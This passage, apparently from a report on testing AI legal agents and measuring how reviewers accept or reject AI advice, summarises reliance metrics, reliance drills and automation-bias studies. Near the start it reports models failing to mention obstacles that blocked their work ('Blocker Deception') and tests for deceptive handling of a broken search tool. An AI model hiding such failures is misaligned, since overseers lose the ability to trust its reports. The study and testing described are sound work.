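**A false premise.** The lawyer asks what conditions the supplier attached to its consent in March, but the supplier never consented. *Hallucination-Free?* included 22 questions of this kind, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. The tools were more accurate on these than on the other types of question, though they didn't always detect the false premise. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided.

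To test how an agent handles conflicting documents, a tester can give it a folder containing a signed amendment that removes an exception and a later, unsigned draft that restores it. The agent's memo should mention both documents and explain which one applies. An agent that leaves out the conflict might cite only the draft, and a reviewer who checked that citation would find nothing wrong.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at admitting these problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially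 reduced the omissions. A firm should therefore test an agent with the instructions it will use in practice.

Tools can fail as well as files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a "Broken Search Tool" test among its checks for deceptive interactions with users. A firm can run its own version by disabling the contract search and checking whether the agent reports the failure in its memo.

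Sometimes the agent should ask a question before it starts. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking for missing information when the answer could change the outcome. To test this, the lawyer could leave the buyer's steel mill out of both the request and the file. The agent would pass if it asked whether the buyer competes with the supplier, or if it stated its assumption about this next to the conclusion. A general warning on the last page that facts may vary wouldn't be enough.

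### Building a test from past cases

An organisation's closed cases are good test material because somebody already knows the answers. A law firm might choose 40 past contract questions, mostly routine ones with a few that caused trouble. It should choose them before it sees how the agent performs, because selecting cases the agent is known to fail would make its error rate look too high.

For each case, the firm rebuilds the folder as it stood on the day of the request. It has to remove the original memo and any later emails that reveal the answer, or the agent could copy from them. It should also save copies of any web pages involved, because pages change and links break.

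An expert then writes the rubric and marks the passages that support the correct conclusion. The firm can make defective versions of the same case by removing a document, putting a false statement in the request or adding a conflicting draft. Each version needs its own rubric.

The graders can use a table like the one for the steel memo, starting with the claims that affect the decision. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a useful test of the grading instructions. Three people graded the answers, then a fourth graded a random sample of 48 using only the written criteria, without seeing the others' grades. The fourth person's grades matched the others' on 85.4% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.77. A firm could use those figures as a benchmark for its own graders.

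The most informative score combines the results for the complete and defective versions of each case. Suppose the agent answers 36 of the 40 complete cases correctly and notices the missing document in 30 of the defective ones, but does both in only 27 cases. Its combined score is 27 out of 40, or 68%, which counts only the cases where the agent answered correctly when it had every document and held back when one was missing. The margin of error is about 15 points, so a test of this size can identify a bad agent but can't distinguish between two similar ones.

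The firm will probably use the failures to improve the agent's instructions, and the score on those 40 cases will then rise even if the agent does no better on new work. To measure real improvement, the firm needs a second set of cases that nobody used to change the instructions.

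## Measuring whether users accept right advice and reject wrong advice

Some wrong memos will reach the lawyer however well a firm tests its agent. The damage they do depends on whether the lawyer can tell them from the right ones. Researchers measure this skill in controlled experiments, and firms can measure it less precisely in live work.

### Why a survey of trust isn't enough

The easiest method is to ask lawyers how much they trust the agent, but their answers may not match how much they rely on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

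Asking people how much they rely on an AI system gives only a rough idea of how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less.

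Even if a survey perfectly predicted how often lawyers follow the agent, it would not show whether the agent was right when they did.

### Deciding twice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The researchers know the correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this two-step design.

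A user's answer before seeing the advice matters because a lawyer who agrees with the agent may have already held the same view. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures reliance only when the person and the system initially disagree.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. The table shows how Raees and Papangelis label them under three views of reliance. The case counts are invented, for a lawyer who answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a sale needs consent:

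| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
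| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

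The traditional view, taken in ten of the 22 studies, compares only the advice with the final decision and ignores the first answer. Its weakness is that it credits the lawyer for the 40 cases in which the lawyer and the AI were both right from the start, even though the advice changed nothing.

Another ten studies used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It counts only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first.

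The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, classifies reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Only two studies used it. Its labels can be confusing, because a lawyer who drops a wrong answer because of right advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", even though this is what the firm wants.

### Two ratios from one test

Schemmer and colleagues summarise the appropriateness view in two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after seeing right advice:

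RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after seeing wrong advice:

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

The lawyer in the table received right advice after 40 wrong first answers and corrected 28 of them, so RAIR is 28/40, or 0.70. The lawyer also received wrong advice after 15 right first answers and kept 6 of them, so RSR is 6/15, or 0.40. This lawyer is fairly good at accepting right advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice.

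Researchers report the two ratios as a pair, and *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) plots them as a point on a chart. Averaging them would hide cases where one rises and the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features the AI had used, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

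Studies also use different denominators for "over-reliance", so anyone comparing two studies needs to check the denominators first. The lawyer in the table ended up with the wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong, or 70%. In 15 of those 20 cases the lawyer had started out right, and switched to the wrong answer in 9 of them, or 60%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 9 cases by all 55 initial disagreements, which gives 16%.

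The 70% figure is the most relevant for oversight because it includes the five cases in which the lawyer and the agent made the same mistake. RAIR and RSR leave these cases out, but the errors still reach the client. They are also the hardest to catch, because the advice confirms what the lawyer already thinks.

The two-step design has drawbacks too. As Schoeffer and colleagues note, people may stick to their first answer, and many real decisions involve no independent first answer. A lawyer who uses an agent to save time won't write a separate memo first. Most of the experiments are also unlike legal work, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

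The count is more complicated when people have more than two options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If someone first answers "cold" and the AI then suggests "influenza", both answers may be wrong, and neither ratio covers that case. A memo with dozens of claims can be partly right in far more ways.

### Good judgement or a habit of saying yes

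A lawyer can score well just by accepting most of a good agent's advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, treats the lawyer's ability to tell right advice from wrong as separate from their general readiness to accept advice.

Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Under the simplest version of the theory, discrimination is

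*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the person's threshold for accepting advice is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Someone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has a *d′* of zero, whether that rate is 20% or 95%. A lower *c* means the person accepts advice more readily.

A lawyer who accepts 90% of right memos and 60% of wrong ones is about as good at telling them apart as a colleague who accepts 70% and 30%, because both have a *d′* of about 1.0. If 90% of the memos are right, the first lawyer makes the correct decision 85% of the time and the colleague only 70%, but the first lawyer also accepts twice as many wrong memos. If only half the memos are right, the colleague is correct 70% of the time and the first lawyer 65%.

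A reviewer's accuracy depends on the quality of the agent as well as the reviewer's own skill, so a firm that compares its lawyers by accuracy alone may reward the one who reads the least of the agent's output.

### When more information only produced more agreement

A preregistered experiment shows that an improvement in accuracy can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had set the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

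One group saw only the overall advice. Other groups also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details, an explanation, or both:

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
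| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last column "appropriate reliance", and it was about five points higher in the fourth group than in the first. But participants in the fourth group accepted more right advice (by 9.6 points) and also more wrong advice (by 8.4 points).

Putting these rates into the formula gives a *d′* of 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the fourth. Both are low, and the difference could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.14 even if every trial counts as independent. If *d′* had stayed at 0.31 and only the readiness to accept advice had changed, the score would still have risen to about 65.8%.

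This greater readiness to accept advice raised the score only because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right on 40% of the listings, the same changes in acceptance would have lowered the score by about one point.

Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. Participants rejected it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the rejected advice was right. Even the best result in the experiment, 66.9%, is therefore poor for a human check on this AI. These results may not hold for professional reviewers, since the study excluded car dealers and appraisers and gave participants no feedback to learn from.

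When the separate assessments agreed with each other, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When they conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, even though the same model had produced both assessments and the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

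The experiment did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so its data can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR. A participant who accepted right advice may have changed their mind or already had the same answer.

### Comparing people with the best use of the advice

A score of 74% could be good or bad, depending on the highest score possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

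The lawyer answered 55 of the 100 questions correctly alone and 74 with the agent's advice. The agent alone answered 80 correctly. Guo and colleagues define the baseline as the better of the two solo scores, which here is 80.

Suppose the 55 disagreements were of two kinds that the lawyer could have told apart. The agent was right in 36 of the 40 that involved domestic contracts, and the lawyer was right in 11 of the 15 that involved foreign law. An ideal decision-maker would follow the agent on domestic contracts and the lawyer on foreign ones, which gives 36 + 11 = 47 right answers. Adding the 40 cases where both were right gives the benchmark of 87, which is 13 more than the lawyer got right.

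The lawyer switched to the agent's answer in 37 of the 55 disagreements, while the ideal decision-maker would have switched in 40. Limited to 37 switches, the ideal decision-maker would make them all on domestic contracts and score about 84.6. Switching slightly too rarely therefore accounts for 2.4 of the lawyer's 13 lost answers, and switching in the wrong cases accounts for the other 10.6.

Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 7 answers here. That gives a reliance loss of 0.34 and a discrimination loss of 1.51. This lawyer would gain two or three answers at best from being told to trust the agent more, but could gain far more from learning to spot the foreign-law cases.

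The method also explains how the same lawyer can show both over-reliance and under-reliance. This lawyer followed wrong advice in 9 of the 15 cases where their own first answer was right, which most studies would call over-reliance. But the lawyer also followed the agent less often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which Guo and colleagues call under-reliance. The underlying problem is poor discrimination between right and wrong advice.

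Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Relying on the AI too often or too rarely explained only a small part of the remaining loss. The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard because it makes perfect use of every clue in the case. The calculation also requires the user's first answer and the correct answer for every question, which firms rarely have.

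### Planting errors in real work

A firm can deliberately create wrong answers to test whether users reject them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice and recording whether the user notices. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

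Their procedure has five steps, which a law firm could apply like this:

1. **Choose the error.** The firm might add a false notice period or delete the paragraph about the amendment. The mistake has to matter, and it has to be one that the lawyer would probably avoid when working without the agent.
2. **Assess the risk.** The firm works out what would happen if the lawyer missed the error, and whether it could stop the memo in time.
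3. **Run the drill.** The altered memo arrives in the normal queue, without warning.
4. **Look for harm.** The firm checks that nobody has acted on the false memo and explains the drill to the lawyer.
5. **Respond to the result.** Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning and moving to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the firm may need to change the way it works.

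A language model can generate the planted errors. When instructed to mislead the user, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer and a plausible explanation for a medical exam question that it usually got right. Someone should still check each planted error, since some might be too obvious or accidentally correct.

The main safeguard is to reveal a planted error before it can do harm. In Hunter and colleagues' example, an AI drafts emails from doctors to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted mistake. If the doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks it. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. A law firm's software could likewise hold an approved memo, show the lawyer the planted error and restore the original text. It would also have to stop the lawyer from copying the false paragraph into another document before the error is revealed.

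Some work is too dangerous for live drills. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. People may behave differently there because they expect a test.

Employees who fear that a drill could trick them at any moment may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to an AI tool that the firm doesn't monitor. It seems fairest to tell everyone that drills take place, without saying when, and to keep individual results out of performance reviews. Drills also give users practice, but using them for measurement is still only a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results.

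### What five passes prove

Drills produce little data about any one person. A reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors has a 17% chance of catching five out of five (0.7⁵), so a perfect record doesn't show the reviewer is excellent. Five catches out of five are consistent with a true catch rate as low as 55%, using the same 5% cut-off as the rule of three. To show that a lawyer catches at least 90% of planted errors, the firm would need 29 drills without a miss, which would take almost two and a half years at one drill a month.

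A single failure proves just as little. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five drills.

Pooling the results across lawyers works much better. If 40 lawyers each go through five drills and together catch 140 of the 200 errors, the firm can estimate their overall catch rate at 70%, give or take about 6 points. The margin will be somewhat wider if some lawyers are much better than others. The firm can also compare types of error, and may find that lawyers catch most false notice periods but few missing amendments.

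As with any catch rate, the firm also needs to know how often the same lawyers reject sound memos. The results apply only to real errors about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

### The airport version

Airport security has used planted errors for more than twenty years, through a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial if they raised the alarm, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. The test takes seconds and requires no real weapon.

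The method suits screening because each screener checks many bags, so results accumulate quickly. Real bombs are so rare that a screener's record with them would reveal almost nothing about performance. The artificial threats also keep screeners used to seeing something dangerous on the screen.

Memo review is harder to test this way. A lawyer may review only a few memos a day and spend an hour on one. A false paragraph must also fit the rest of the text, and a missing amendment leaves nothing to see. In both screening and legal review, people may learn to recognise the artificial cases. If a firm's planted errors are always wrong dates, its lawyers will become good at checking dates.

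### What reviewers leave in the logs

Software already records how often reviewers accept advice, how much they edit it and how long they spend on it. These signals are easy to collect and require no planted errors, but they are much weaker evidence.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers accept right advice and reject wrong advice. If the agent is right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 90% of its memos. So does a reviewer who rejects every tenth memo without reading any of them, but that reviewer catches only about 10% of the errors. The rate is more informative when the agent's quality changes. If a faulty update doubles the number of wrong memos and reviewers still accept just as many, they aren't adjusting to the drop in quality.

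The amount a user edits AI advice doesn't alone show whether they judged it correctly. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how closely 47 people's writing about a short story matched an AI suggestion. On the analytical task, the vocabulary overlap was 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.104 for people who hadn't seen the suggestion. All the suggestions were accurate, so the extra overlap wasn't evidence of a mistake, and Welzel and Vincent call it "adoption" to distinguish it from over-reliance. A lawyer might copy a correct memo word for word, or reword a wrong one and keep the error.

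Reading time is useful only when it is very short. A lawyer who approves a page-and-a-half memo after 20 seconds hasn't read it, but one who leaves the memo open for half an hour may have been doing something else.

Combinations of actions may reveal more about overreliance than single actions do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. People whose final work contained fewer of these errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who accepted more errors often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's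 answer.

Some of those who accepted errors had first hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, so a firm can't take a question to the agent as proof that the lawyer checked the memo. Opening the contract file is a better sign, because it gives the lawyer a chance to find something the agent missed.

Liu and colleagues found these patterns among participants from two universities, and the patterns may not hold for lawyers. A firm can test a signal such as reading time before relying on it. It could take 100 memos that lawyers approved in under a minute without opening a source and 100 chosen at random from the remaining approvals, then have a colleague grade all 200 without knowing which group each came from. If the quick approvals contain no more errors than the others, reading time is a poor way to find careless reviews at that firm.

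## How often human reviewers miss wrong advice

When researchers deliberately give people wrong AI advice, people often follow it, even specialists working in their own field. But the AI in most of these experiments is wrong far more often than one a firm would buy, so the rates at which people miss errors don't directly apply to ordinary work.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

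The table uses group sizes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column assumes that the published rates apply to the 40 later images:

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
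| 13 months | 11 | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| Accepting everything | – | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the advice was wrong. Overall, they did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion.

The advice may not explain the whole drop. The radiologists never rated the images without advice, so some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. The 46% is a rough figure because the most experienced group had only five people.

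Two smaller studies did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though each group supplied only 30 readings of these scans.

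*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A lawyer makes the same kind of mistake by not looking for an amendment that the memo doesn't mention.

Reviewers sometimes follow wrong advice even when they recognise the right answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee doctors on breast images with wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's plan to follow the AI.

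### Film questions and the loss of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

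When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with access to it answered 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of questions without the AI and 6% when they could ask it. The number of correct answers also fell, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. The effect was about as strong in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

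In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. In the first of the three, payment raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for advice slightly less often. But they still declined only 2% of the questions and answered about 81% wrong. At that rate they would lose about 38 cents each over six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without AI, while either group would lose nothing by declining every question.

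### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person still directs the work. Their three experiments, run at the Wharton School with a small additional online sample, involved 1,372 people.

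Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

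In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

The results show that people followed wrong answers, but not that they did so without thinking. Some may have considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Nobody had told them that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time, so deferring to it may have been reasonable by Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" standard.

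The third experiment weakens that defence. One group earned money for correct answers and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). Their *d′*, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

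Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so it's unclear which of them helped. A lawyer is unlikely to get the same benefit from feedback, because nobody reveals the correct answer seconds after the lawyer approves a memo.

### Ordinary work and tasks chosen to make the AI fail

An AI that is wrong half the time can still help people on average. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with right and wrong answers equally common, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. If people followed advice the same way at any error rate, the chatbot would help whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time.

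The film questions are an even more extreme case. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them. All three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. With advice from one of these models, participants would probably have scored higher than they did without AI. Nobody has tested whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the advice were usually right.

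A better AI raises average accuracy, but reviewers may not catch a larger share of its mistakes. They could catch fewer in ordinary work than in the laboratory, since people may pay less attention when errors are rare. They could also catch more, because a lawyer knows more about contracts than most people know about film costumes, can check the file, and risks their reputation by missing an error. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

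Results in mammography can be very different with a real system. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial shows that people can benefit from AI on the same kind of task where Dratsch and colleagues found serious failures, although these figures don't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

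People can also use advice too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of differing quality. The participants used the advice less than they could have.

### Doctors with AI, doctors without it and AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources. Without knowing which group each doctor was in, graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

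The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so good advice was available, but the doctors gained little or nothing from it. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, though the trial didn't test either explanation. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, so the 92% partly reflects their skill with the model.

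Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The AI and the doctor each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The paper gives the AI's score alone as 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, and this score didn't differ to a statistically significant degree from that of either assisted group.

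Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their design. That is plausible, but the doctors in their trial were also more used to AI. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also appears to come from the answers that doctors in the second-opinion group gave before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of that group's improvement could come from taking another look at the case.

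In that group, after doctors saw the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The doctors' answers also seemed to influence the AI's. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, 48% of the AI's analyses, which were supposed to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Likewise, if an agent sees a lawyer's opinion before writing its own, its agreement may not be an independent second opinion.

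*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did an average of 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would move an average performer to about the 74th percentile. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The shortfall was greatest in decision tasks.

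Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments predate today's language models. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises newer meta-analyses, which also find that clinicians with language models do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varies widely, and studies that found no benefit may have gone unpublished.

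Emanuel and colleagues go further in an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to the medical information service epocrates, they think AI alone will probably soon do better on five basic cognitive tasks in medicine than doctors who use AI.

A reviewer can be useful even without increasing the number of correct decisions. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 memos, of which 100 are wrong. If the lawyer stops 40 of the wrong memos but also rejects 45 of the right ones, the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 895. The review could still save money if an unnecessary request for consent costs much less than selling the business in breach of contract. The lawyer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that the buyer owns a steel mill.

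### Which causes researchers have tested

Lack of expertise is one of the better-supported reasons that reviewers miss wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues and the aneurysm study both found that wrong advice influenced inexperienced readers most. Researchers can't assign experience at random, so other differences between the groups may contribute. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill, which suggests that low confidence played a part.

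Using AI may also weaken existing expertise. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it in the three months after. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

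In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people solved fewer puzzles than those without a time limit, both with and without the chatbot. But when they consulted it, they followed 72% of its wrong answers, compared with 75% for people without a limit. The deadline seems to have harmed their own reasoning without making them more willing to accept wrong advice. A deadline might do more harm when a lawyer has to open several contracts to check a memo, but this experiment can't show that.

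A run of correct advice probably builds trust, so Dratsch and colleagues put ten correct suggestions first. Because every radiologist saw these suggestions, the study can't show how much difference they made. A direct test would need a second group that encountered errors from the start.

AI helps more with screening than with diagnosis, possibly because its screening results are easier to check. When an AI marks a spot on an image, a doctor can inspect it in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez considers this explanation plausible but found no study that tested it directly. If this explanation is correct, a contract memo is more like a diagnosis than a screening result, because checking the memo properly means rereading the contracts.

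Only indirect evidence supports the popular explanation that reviewers miss wrong advice because it is fluently written. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond, but didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. Bokov and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which explanations from a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some explanations contained errors. Fluency can't be the whole cause, because the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study followed a suggested category that came with no persuasive prose.

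In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect reviewers, since physicians trained in AI literacy still reasoned worse in one trial when the advice was wrong.

### Invented cases and corrected reports

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. With a few exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. Some cases involve lawyers, and others involve people who represented themselves.

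The best-known case of lawyers citing decisions invented by AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in 2023. The lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents questioned the citations, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

The database shows that lawyers miss invented sources even when their clients' cases and their own reputations are at stake, and that they kept missing them long after the Mata case became famous, despite court rules on the use of AI. Trivial tasks and low pay therefore do not fully explain the laboratory results.

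The count can't measure how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers prepare with AI. The database grew by 729 decisions in less than five months. That would be about one decision for every 140 documents if they came from 100,000 AI-assisted documents, or one for every 14,000 if they came from ten million. The growth also doesn't prove that lawyers are becoming more careless. More of them may be using AI, judges may be checking more citations, and Charlotin may be finding older decisions.

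The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Many of these are probably citations to real cases that don't support the claim, which are harder to catch than citations to invented cases.

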